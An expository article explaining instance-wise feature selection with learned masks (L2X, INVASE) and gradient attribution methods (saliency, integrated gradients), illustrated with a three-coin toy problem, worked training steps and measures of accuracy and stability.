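# Learned masks and gradient saliency for feature selection: accuracy and stability of the explanations

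## Selecting the features behind one prediction

Instance-wise feature selection means choosing, separately for each input, the features that matter for its prediction. A feature is one measured quantity in the input, such as a patient's age, a pixel of an image or a word of a film review. A classifier is a function that takes the features of an input and returns a probability for each possible class, such as "enlarged heart" and "normal". Training sets the classifier's internal numbers using examples whose class is already known. A neural network has so many of these numbers that reading them gives little idea why it predicted "enlarged heart" for a particular patient. Instance-wise feature selection tries to explain that prediction with a short list of the patient's features.

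Statisticians have long selected features globally, meaning once for a whole dataset. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced instance-wise selection, which selects features separately for each input, to explain an existing model. The argument for this is that a feature's relevance varies from one input to another. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the examples of diagnosis, which can follow different paths in different patients, and education policies that work better for some groups of students than for others.

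### Three coins

A toy problem makes the difference concrete. Take three features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each an independent fair coin with the value +1 or -1. The class $y$ equals $x_1$ when $x_3 = -1$, and it equals $x_2$ when $x_3 = +1$. One formula covers both cases:

$$y = \frac{1 - x_3}{2}\,x_1 + \frac{1 + x_3}{2}\,x_2$$

Suppose a classifier is given only two of the three coins. If they are the same two for every input, it can be right for at most 75% of inputs, whichever two they are. For instance, $x_1$ and $x_3$ determine $y$ when $x_3 = -1$, but the classifier has to guess when $x_3 = +1$. If the pair can change with the input, so that the classifier is given $x_1$ and $x_3$ when $x_3 = -1$ but $x_2$ and $x_3$ when $x_3 = +1$, it can be right every time.

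Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, give a formal definition of what instance-wise selection is after. For an input $x^{(i)}$, it is the smallest set $S$ of features for which

$$F(y \mid x_S = x_S^{(i)}) = F(y \mid x = x^{(i)}).$$

Here $x_S$ is the input cut down to the features in $S$, and $F$ gives the probability of each class. In words: somebody who sees only the features in $S$ should arrive at the same probabilities for $y$ as somebody who sees everything. For the input $x_1 = +1$, $x_2 = -1$, $x_3 = -1$ the class is +1, and the probabilities work out like this:

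| Coins shown | Probability that y = +1 |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

So the relevant features for this input are $x_1$ and $x_3$. Flipping the coin $x_2$ would change nothing. Over the whole population, all three features are relevant: $x_3$ for every input, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for half of the inputs each.

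The definition doesn't always give a single set. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, as they do for half of all inputs, those two coins determine $y$ just as well as $x_3$ and the coin it selects. People who build such test problems usually break the tie using the rule that generated the data. In one dataset by Chen, Song and colleagues, a first feature determines which group of four other features produces the response, and they count that feature and the active group as the true answer. The same convention gives $\{x_1, x_3\}$ or $\{x_2, x_3\}$ for the coins.

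Taken alone, $x_3$ carries no information about $y$, since the probability stays at one half whichever way the coin falls. It only determines which other coin counts. Jethani and colleagues call such a feature a control-flow feature. Their medical example is troponin, a laboratory marker of heart injury, in patients who come in with chest pain. An abnormal value means that the doctor should use cardiac imaging to judge the risk of death. If the value is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

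Ellinson and colleagues use a somewhat wider notion, the switch feature, which matters because of the range its value falls into, not the exact value. Their example is a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or above. Temperature belongs in the explanation for every day, although it brings in no income itself.

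### Sets and scores

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls methods that return a set of features feature selection and methods that score every feature feature attribution, and notes that attribution is the usual approach. Learning to Explain and INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) train a second network to choose the set. Saliency and integrated gradients compute scores from the classifier's gradients.

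Sorting features by score and keeping the top $k$ turns scores into a set, but a set can't be turned back into scores because it doesn't record how much each feature counted (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018, *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*). The conversion also requires choosing $k$. The right $k$ is two for every input in the coin example, but in the café example it is three on a cold day and four on a warm one. Learning to Explain uses one $k$ for all inputs, whereas INVASE can choose sets of different sizes.

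### What the model uses and what the data contain

In the definition above, Jethani and colleagues let $F$ be either the distribution that produced the data or a trained model. The choice can change which features count as relevant. For example, a classifier for the coin problem might learn only to output $x_1$, which is right for 75% of inputs. For the input in the table, $x_1$ and $x_3$ are relevant under the data distribution, but this classifier uses only $x_1$. An explanation that included $x_3$ would therefore be correct for the data distribution but not for the classifier.

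The same thing happens with sound models when features are correlated. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They scored the features with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. The calculation requires an assumption about the features not yet added. If they are assumed to vary independently of those already added, body mass index gets a score of zero, which seems fair because the model doesn't use it. If they are assumed to vary as they do in the data, given the features already added, body mass index gets credit because it correlates with features that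 the model does use.

Which of these is right depends on the purpose of the explanation. A person refused a loan wants to know what to change, so only the bank's model matters. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated such changes by setting each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were chosen using the scores that break the correlations than when they were chosen using the scores that respect them. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in one particular fitted model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the scores that respect the correlations found more of the 40.

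*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, still separates the effect of forcing a feature to a value from the effect of observing that value. It also supports the advice that any paper reporting Shapley scores should name the version used.

Learning to Explain, as originally presented, explains the model, because it selects features to predict the classifier's own output. If a researcher replaces that output with the recorded labels, the method explains the data instead, so it is worth checking which of the two a given experiment used.

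### Three things called accuracy

A claim that an explanation is "accurate" can refer to at least three different measurements.

Predictive accuracy is how often a predictor gets the target right from the selected features. Recovery is how well the selected features match those known to be relevant, and it is measured by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the method selected, and the false discovery rate is the share of selected features that are not relevant. For the input in the table, a method that selects $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a true positive rate of one half and a false discovery rate of one half. Selecting all three coins gives a true positive rate of 1 and a false discovery rate of one third. Recovery is the most direct of the measurements, but it requires knowing the relevant features beforehand. They are rarely known for real data, so much of the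 evidence comes from synthetic problems.

A selection can also be scored by how often it agrees with the explained model. Chen, Song and colleagues measured this for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They kept ten words of each review, replaced the rest with zeros, ran the same network again and counted how often its classification matched the one for the full review. This measure, which they called post-hoc accuracy, doesn't depend on the reviewer's actual opinion. Their network misclassified about one review in ten, and on those reviews a selection that reproduces the mistake counts as a match in post-hoc accuracy but as an error in predictive accuracy.

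For scores there is a finer version of agreement, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call infidelity. Change the input by some amount $I$, multiply the change in each feature by that feature's score $\Phi$, and add up the products. If the scores describe the model well, the sum should equal the resulting change in the model's output $f$. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two:

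$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right]$$

Infidelity depends on which changes $I$ the experimenter averages over, so low values in two papers can mean different things.

The measurements can differ widely for the same explanation. For the classifier that always outputs $x_1$, the set $\{x_1\}$ is exactly the right explanation for every input. It gives 100% agreement with the model and 75% predictive accuracy. But judged against the rule that generated the data, its recovery is poor, with an average true positive rate of 25% and an average false discovery rate of 50%.

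### Two kinds of stability

Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Yeh and colleagues measure something close to it, the largest change in the scores anywhere within a small distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f,x') - \Phi(f,x)\|$$

A low value means a stable explanation. The formula does not require the prediction to stay the same, so an experimenter has to check that separately.

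Retraining stability is how little an explanation changes when training is repeated with another random seed or another sample of the data. Nogueira and colleagues studied it for global selection, where each run yields one set of features for the whole dataset. They draw many samples from the data, select features on each, and compare the sets. They show that the average number of features that two of these sets share equals $\bar{k} - \sum_f s_f^2$, where $\bar{k}$ is the average size of a set and $s_f^2$ is the variance, across runs, of whether feature $f$ is selected. For instance-wise selection, one would make the same comparison separately for each input.

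Raw overlap can make a method look more stable than it is. If a method picks two of the three coins at random on every run, two runs will still share 4/3 coins on average, out of a possible 2, so chance alone produces an overlap of two-thirds. Nogueira and colleagues therefore require a stability measure to correct for chance, and to reach its maximum if and only if all the selected sets are identical.

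That last requirement is sensible, but it also shows the limits of stability as evidence. A method that returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every input, without using the input or the classifier, is perfectly stable in both senses. On the coin problem, its true positive rate is one half for every input, and it never includes $x_3$. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about scores, noting that a constant explanation has the best possible sensitivity but is useless.

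Instability is not always a fault in a method. When the café's thermometer moves from 19.9°C to 20.1°C, the right explanation changes, even if the predicted profit stays the same. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree, one training run might select $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and the next the pair that includes $x_3$, and both sets satisfy the formal definition. But a list that changes with the random seed is a poor guide for someone who wants to act on an explanation, even if each list is defensible.

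The question for both families of methods is when a method can do well on accuracy and still give importance that nobody should rely on. In the coin example, suppose a method selects features for each input, and a predictor that receives only those features predicts $y$ correctly every time. Did the selected features include $x_3$, and would the method select the same coins if both were retrained with a different seed?

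## How Learning to Explain and INVASE learn a mask

Learning to Explain (L2X) and INVASE have the same basic design. A network called the selector receives the whole input and outputs a mask, a list of ones and zeros saying which features to show. Another network, the predictor, receives the input with the remaining features hidden and predicts the target. Training adjusts both networks until the predictor predicts well from few features. After training, the selector alone produces the explanations.

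The selector is the harder network to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. But a feature is either shown or hidden, so a slight change to the selector usually leaves the mask and the error unchanged. The gradient is then zero and doesn't show which way to change the numbers. Trying every mask is also impractical, since 100 features allow about $10^{30}$ of them. L2X trains with a nearly binary mask that can change smoothly. INVASE keeps binary masks, draws them at random, and adjusts their probabilities according to how well each one performed.

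### What L2X maximises

Chen, Song and colleagues fix a number $k$ of features and look for the selector whose chosen features have the highest mutual information with the classifier's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write $P_m$ for the probabilities given by the classifier that needs explaining, $Y$ for the class and $X_S$ for the selected features. Then

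$$I(X_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_m(Y\mid X_S)}{P_m(Y)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_m(Y\mid X_S)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

The constant is the uncertainty about $Y$ before any features are revealed, which the selector cannot change. The selector should therefore choose features that predict the classifier's output well.

If a classifier has learned the three-coin rule perfectly, its uncertainty about $y$ before it sees any coins is $\log 2$, or 0.69 (all numbers below use natural logarithms). Showing it $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every input removes half of that uncertainty on average, because those two coins determine the class only when they agree. Showing it $x_3$ and the coin that $x_3$ points to removes all of it.

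Chen, Song and colleagues prove that the best selector can work one input at a time. For each $x$ it picks the set $S$ with the smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[\log\frac{1}{P_m(Y\mid x_S)}\;\middle|\;x\right],$$

where the average runs over the classes with the probabilities that the classifier gives on the full input. For $x_1=+1$, $x_2=-1$, $x_3=-1$ and $k=2$, this quantity is 0 for $\{x_1,x_3\}$ and 0.69 for either of the other pairs. With $k=1$ the winner is $x_1$ alone, at 0.29, and the control-flow feature $x_3$ drops out of the explanation.

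### A bound in place of the exact probabilities

The difficulty is $P_m(Y\mid x_S)$. The classifier takes complete inputs, so to find out what it would predict from two coins, one has to average its output over everything the hidden features could have been, given the visible ones. For images or text nobody can do that exactly. L2X therefore introduces a substitute distribution $Q_S(Y\mid x_S)$ and relies on a standard inequality:

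$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_m(Y\mid X_S)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q_S(Y\mid X_S)\right].$$

The two sides are equal only if $Q_S$ matches the true probabilities. Suppose only $x_1=+1$ is visible, so the true probability of $y=+1$ is 3/4, but $Q$ predicts 0.6. The left side is $0.75\log 0.75+0.25\log 0.25=-0.56$ and the right side is $0.75\log 0.6+0.25\log 0.4=-0.61$. Improving $Q$ brings the right side closer to the left, while improving the selector raises the left side. L2X maximises the right side over $Q$ and the selector together, which is called maximising a variational lower bound.

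Strictly, $Q$ needs a separate distribution for every possible set of $k$ features. In the film-review experiment, each review was cut or padded to 400 words and $k$ was ten, giving roughly $2.6\times10^{19}$ sets. L2X uses a single network $g_\alpha$, with parameters $\alpha$, for all of them. The network takes the full-length input with the hidden features set to zero. For text, L2X first converts each word to a vector, then hides a word by setting its vector to zero.

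This network is L2X's predictor. Filling in hidden values with zeros is harmless for the coins, which are never zero. It works less well for a feature such as blood pressure rescaled so that the average is zero, because the predictor can't distinguish a hidden reading from an average one.

### Making the choice of features smooth

The selector, with parameters $\theta$, outputs a weight $w_i$ for each feature. L2X treats the weights as the logarithms of selection probabilities, up to a common constant. One can sample a feature with those probabilities by drawing $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each feature, computing the Gumbel noise $G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and picking the feature with the largest $w_i+G_i$.

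Picking the largest is the step that jumps. L2X replaces it with a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one:

$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(w_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(w_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. When it is low, the feature with the largest sum gets nearly the whole share, so $C$ is close to a list of zeros with a single 1. $C$ still changes smoothly with the weights. Because the randomness comes from $G$, which doesn't depend on the selector, gradients can pass through $C$ to the weights.

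Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) introduced the distribution of such vectors in *The Concrete Distribution*, and the procedure is also called Gumbel-softmax. The draws are discrete at temperature zero. At any higher temperature, they note, the gradients are biased for the discrete problem but unbiased for the smoothed one, and they vary little from draw to draw. L2X therefore solves a slightly different problem from the stated one. Chen, Song and colleagues keep the temperature $\tau$ at 0.1 in all their experiments.

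One such vector selects roughly one feature. To select several, L2X draws $k$ of them independently and takes the largest entry for each feature:

$$V_i=\max_{j=1,\dots,k}C_i^{\,j}.$$

The result represents at most $k$ features, and often fewer, because independent draws can pick the same feature more than once. With $k=2$ and equal weights on the three coins, this happens a third of the time. Repeats don't become less common as the selector improves. A selector that has learned to put half the probability on $x_1$ and half on $x_3$ will still draw the same coin twice in half of all cases, leaving the predictor with only one. Drawing without repeats would avoid this, but Chen, Song and colleagues chose independent draws because they are easier to smooth.

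Putting the pieces together, L2X maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_y P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha(V\odot X,\,y)\right]$$

over $\theta$ and $\alpha$ together. Here $V\odot X$ multiplies each feature by its entry in $V$, and $g_\alpha(\cdot,y)$ is the predictor's probability for class $y$. Once training is over, the randomness goes. The selector computes its weights for a new input, and the $k$ features with the largest weights are the explanation, so a finished explanation has exactly $k$ features even though the masks in training often had fewer.

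### One training step of L2X

Suppose the input is $x=(+1,-1,-1)$, the classifier gives $y=+1$ a probability of 0.90, and $k=2$. The selector is still poor, with weights $(0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.0)$. If training stopped here, the explanation would be $x_1$ and $x_2$.

1. Draw Gumbel noise twice. Let the draws be $(0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.6)$ and $(-0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.5)$. Adding the weights gives $(1.1,\ 0.4,\ 0.6)$ and $(0.0,\ 0.2,\ 0.5)$.
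2. Divide by 0.1 and apply the softmax. This gives $C^1=(0.99,\ 0.00,\ 0.01)$ and $C^2=(0.01,\ 0.05,\ 0.95)$.
3. Take the larger entry for each coin, so that $V=(0.99,\ 0.05,\ 0.95)$. By luck, the noise has picked out $x_1$ and $x_3$.
4. Feed the predictor $V\odot x=(0.99,\ -0.05,\ -0.95)$. Say it gives $y=+1$ a probability of 0.70. The objective is $0.9\log0.7+0.1\log0.3=-0.44$. The most it could be is $-0.33$, if the predictor matched the classifier's 0.90.
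5. Send the gradient back. The predictor's numbers shift so that 0.70 moves towards 0.90. For the selector, suppose that small increases in the three entries of $V$ would change the objective at rates of $+0.3$, $-0.1$ and $+0.2$. Passed back through the softmax, these become $+0.01$, $-0.14$ and $+0.13$ for the three weights.

So the weight of $x_2$ falls and the weight of $x_3$ rises, and the explanation soon switches to $x_1$ and $x_3$. The weight of $x_1$ hardly moves because its entry in $V$ is already 0.99. In actual training, each step averages these gradients over a small batch of inputs.

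The gradient passes through the predictor, not the classifier, so L2X needs only the classifier's output probabilities and can explain a model whose internals are inaccessible.

### What INVASE minimises

INVASE starts from the formal definition of instance-wise selection given earlier, the smallest set of features that leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, gives the full derivation. It turns the strict requirement into a cost for each input, made up of the damage done by hiding features and a charge for every feature shown:

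$$L(S)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,p(Y\mid x_{S(x)})\big)+\lambda\,|S(x)|\,\right].$$

$S(x)$ is the set selected for input $x$, $|S(x)|$ is its size, and $\lambda$ is the charge per feature. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x_{S(x)})\right].$$

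Yoon lists the use of this divergence as a difference from L2X, but that seems overstated. The first term inside the brackets doesn't involve the mask, and the second is the quantity that L2X maximises, so both objectives favour the same feature sets for the same target and number of features. The differences that matter are the penalty $\lambda$, which replaces a fixed $k$, and the way INVASE computes its gradient.

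Here is the cost of every possible mask for the input $(+1,-1,-1)$ when $\lambda$ is 0.1:

| Coins shown | Divergence | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| x1 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| x2 | 1.39 | 0.1 | 1.49 |
| x3 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| all three | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The mask that shows the correct pair has the lowest total loss here, but this depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds 0.29, including $x_3$ adds more to the penalty than it removes from the prediction loss, so the lowest-loss mask shows only $x_1$. Above 0.41, the lowest-loss mask shows no features. INVASE users don't have to choose the number of features in an explanation, but they still have to choose how much a feature must contribute to be included.

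### Three networks and a random mask

Neither set of probabilities in the divergence is known, so INVASE trains a network to estimate each. The predictor $f^\phi$ receives the masked input and estimates the class probabilities from it. It also receives the mask itself as a second input, which removes the ambiguity between a hidden feature and one that happens to equal zero. The baseline network $f^\gamma$ receives the complete input. Both learn from the labels by minimising cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The difference between their losses estimates the divergence:

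$$\hat l(x,s)=-\log f^\phi_y(x^{(s)},s)+\log f^\gamma_y(x),$$

where $s$ is the mask, $x^{(s)}$ the masked input and $y$ the correct class.

The selector outputs a probability $p_i$ for each feature, and INVASE decides separately for each feature, with that probability, whether to show it. Such yes-or-no draws are called Bernoulli draws. The probability of a whole mask is the product

$$\pi_\theta(x,s)=\prod_i p_i^{\,s_i}(1-p_i)^{1-s_i}.$$

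No gradient can pass through these draws. INVASE avoids the problem with an identity from reinforcement learning, the field concerned with learning from rewards. Let $R(s)=\hat l(x,s)+\lambda|s|$ be the cost of a mask. The selector should lower the average cost $\sum_s\pi_\theta(x,s)R(s)$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of that average is

$$\sum_s \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x,s)\,R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x,s)\right].$$

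This is the score-function gradient. On the right-hand side, $R(s)$ is just a number multiplying the gradient of the log-probability, so we don't need to differentiate through the predictor or the mask. We can draw a mask, measure its loss, and make the mask more or less likely accordingly. In reinforcement learning terms, the selector is an actor that chooses the mask and the predictor is a critic that supplies the reward, which is why Yoon and colleagues describe the training as actor-critic.

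According to Yoon, this also lets INVASE penalize the exact number of features shown, which has no useful gradient of its own. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) instead describes a penalty on the selector's outputs. The two penalties are equal on average, because with independent draws the expected number of features shown is the sum of the $p_i$.

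### One training step of INVASE

This example uses the same input, with label $+1$. The selector is untrained and gives each coin a probability of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

1. Draw a mask. Suppose it comes out as $(1,0,1)$, the right one.
2. Give the predictor the masked input $(+1,0,-1)$ together with the mask. Say it puts the probability of the correct class at 0.70, a loss of 0.36.
3. Give the baseline network the complete input. Say it arrives at 0.90, a loss of 0.11.
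4. Compute the cost. The unrounded difference between the losses is 0.25, and two features at 0.1 each add 0.20, so $R$ is 0.45.
5. Update the selector. If it computes each $p_i$ by squashing an unrestricted number $a_i$ into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, the gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to $a_i$ is simply $s_i-p_i$, here $(0.5,-0.5,0.5)$. Multiplied by 0.45 this gives $(0.23,-0.23,0.23)$, and the update moves $a$ the opposite way.
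6. Update the predictor and the baseline network so that each gives the correct class a higher probability next time.

Step 5 made the right mask less likely even though the arithmetic is correct, because the cost $R$ is positive for nearly every mask, and a positive cost makes the drawn mask less likely. Bad masks have higher costs, so the update lowers their probability more. If the draw had been $(0,1,0)$ and the predictor had given the correct class a probability of 0.30, the cost would have been 1.20, and the update would have pushed $x_1$ and $x_3$ up and $x_2$ down by 0.60 each, well over twice as much as in step 5. Averaging over all eight masks, with the costs from the table, gives gradients of $-0.13$ for $x_1$, $+0.09$ for $x_2$ and $-0.08$ for $x_3$. The update goes against the gradient, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ become more likely to be selected and $x_2$ less likely.

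So the direction is right on average, but a single step can easily be wrong. The baseline network reduces this noise. Its loss doesn't depend on the sampled mask, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all masks is zero, so subtracting that loss leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The benefit is clearest when a patient's outcome is 50/50 whatever one measures, which makes the predictor's loss about 0.69 for every mask. Subtracting the baseline's loss then removes most of the large, random update that each sampled mask would otherwise give the selector, leaving little besides the penalty for selecting features.

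Covert and colleagues likewise regard the baseline network as mainly a way of reducing variance, and point out that it can be trained independently of the other two. A poor baseline network makes training noisier without changing which masks are best. (Anyone implementing INVASE from the pseudocode in Yoon's thesis should watch the signs: as printed, the predictor and baseline updates would raise the losses that the text correctly says to minimise.)

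### Fixed or variable size

L2X selects the same number of features, $k$, for every input. Chen, Song and colleagues think the user should normally choose $k$, though they also allow for tuning it. Yoon uses a test problem in which about half the inputs have three relevant features and the rest have five. With $k=5$, at least two of the selected features are irrelevant on inputs with three relevant features, so the false discovery rate there is at least 40%. With $k=3$, the true positive rate on inputs with five relevant features can't exceed 60%. These limits apply to any selector with a fixed $k$, however well trained, but not to INVASE, which can select a different number of features for each input.

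INVASE's flexibility has two drawbacks. First, its score-function gradient is noisier than L2X's. Chen, Song and colleagues chose the Concrete relaxation for L2X partly because it had shown lower variance in practice than score-function methods. Second, INVASE outputs a list of probabilities, so showing a doctor one definite list of features requires drawing a mask at random or choosing a cut-off, whereas L2X's ranking immediately gives a set of the required size.

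### Explaining a model or the labels

L2X learns from the classifier's output, so it needs no labels. Standard INVASE learns from recorded labels instead. Covert and colleagues treat INVASE's own predictor as the model it explains, because no other model is used in the training. A hospital that ran standard INVASE on its patient records would therefore learn nothing directly about a risk model it already uses.

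INVASE can switch targets just as L2X can, since Yoon lets $Y$ come from either a dataset or an existing model.

But even when the target is an existing model, neither method runs that model on masked inputs during training. The output of a classifier trained on complete inputs may mean very little when most of the features are set to zero. Both methods avoid this problem by training a new predictor on masked inputs, but the selector then learns from the performance of a substitute, which may not use the features as the original does.

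### Costs

Both methods do nearly all their computation during training. Explaining a new input then takes one forward pass through the selector. LIME fits a simple linear model around each input, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling. Neither needs training beforehand, but both run the original model thousands of times per explanation. Chen, Song and colleagues timed the explanation of 10,000 inputs on one graphics processor. L2X explained them fastest, and it was still much faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP when its training time was included.

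That comparison assumes 10,000 inputs. For only a handful, training a selector takes more computation than it saves, since gradient methods such as saliency need no training and only one backward pass per input. INVASE trains three networks and L2X trains two, but both need only the selector after training. The selector has to be retrained whenever the model changes.

### Trained together

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) counts L2X and INVASE among the methods that use separate networks for selection and prediction, unlike TabNet, which uses a single network for both. The two networks train together. In each step, the predictor trains on the masks that the current selector produces, and the selector then adjusts to produce masks that help that predictor perform well.

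Both derivations assume that the predictor estimates $p(Y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given only the visible values. Covert and colleagues state that INVASE's stated objective matches its algorithm only if the predictor gives exactly this probability. But a predictor trained only on the selector's masks can instead learn the probability of the class given both the visible values and the fact that the selector chose to show them. In the coin example, a selector could show just $x_1$ when $x_3=-1$ and just $x_2$ when $x_3=+1$, while the predictor learned to repeat whichever coin was visible. Together they would be right every time with one feature per input, but $x_3$ would never appear in an explanation, even though it decides whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ gives the class.

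## How saliency and integrated gradients score features

Gradient methods avoid this problem because they need no further training. They calculate how fast the trained classifier's output would change if one feature rose slightly while the others stayed the same. One backward pass through the network gives this rate of change, the derivative, for every feature.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the size of that derivative to explain image classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for one class, the saliency of feature $i$ is

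$$\text{saliency}_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The argument for saliency starts from a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much feature $i$ matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one input, and the weights of that function are the network's derivatives at that input. Pixels with high saliency are therefore those where a small change would alter the score most.

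Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object in the picture, and they used saliency to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Because a saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they first extended it to neighbouring areas of similar colour. Their error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a network trained only on class labels; the winner, which was trained on object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. Their result suggests that salient pixels tend to fall on the object, but it barely tests whether individual pixels are ranked correctly.

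Saliency also depends on units. If a hospital records weight in grams instead of kilograms, and the model makes the same predictions, the saliency of weight falls by a factor of 1,000. This can change how the features of a patient record rank, but it doesn't matter for pixels, which share a scale.

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value removes the dependence on units:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

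Input times gradient multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. In a linear model the score is $x_iw_i$, exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. In other models it estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant along the way. A feature whose value is zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, every pixel of the ball scores zero, even if the classifier recognises the ball perfectly. They also warn that the multiplication makes maps look sharper partly because it copies edges from the photograph.

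### Saturation

A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, which causes trouble when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one feature:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so $f$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. Because of this flattening, called saturation, the derivative at $x=2$ is 0. Saliency and input times gradient are therefore also 0, although $x$ is the only feature and the output would be 0 without it.

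Their solution, integrated gradients, collects derivatives along a path. The user picks a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the derivative over the whole line, and multiplies by the change in the feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

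In the one-feature example with reference 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average derivative is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

That score equals the whole rise in the output, and this is no coincidence. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of each derivative times $(x_i-x_i')$. Integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$, so

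$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.3 means that the feature contributes 0.3 units to the output, and a negative score means that the feature counts against the class. Saliency scores are not measured in units of output.

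A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. In the one-feature example, five steps give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to compare the sum of the scores with the change in output and increase the number of steps if the two differ. Singhi and Kumari complain in *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) that most earlier work left the choice of steps vague.

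Real classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's output for the correct class as a photograph brightens from black to normal. The output rises while the photograph is still dim, then flattens. Integrated gradients therefore gets most of its total from very dark versions of the photograph. Including these versions solves the saturation problem, but the resulting feature scores largely describe how the network responds to images unlike its usual inputs.

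### The gradients of three coins

The coin rule from earlier works as a smooth function if we let the coins take values between $-1$ and $+1$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1-x_3}{2}\,x_1+\frac{1+x_3}{2}\,x_2.$$

Its derivatives are $(1-x_3)/2$ for $x_1$, $(1+x_3)/2$ for $x_2$ and $(x_2-x_1)/2$ for $x_3$. The table gives the scores for two inputs from class $+1$, with all zeros as the reference input. Saliency is the absolute value of the second column.

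| Input | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, -1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| (1, -1, -1) | (1, 0, -1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0.75, -0.25, 0.5) |

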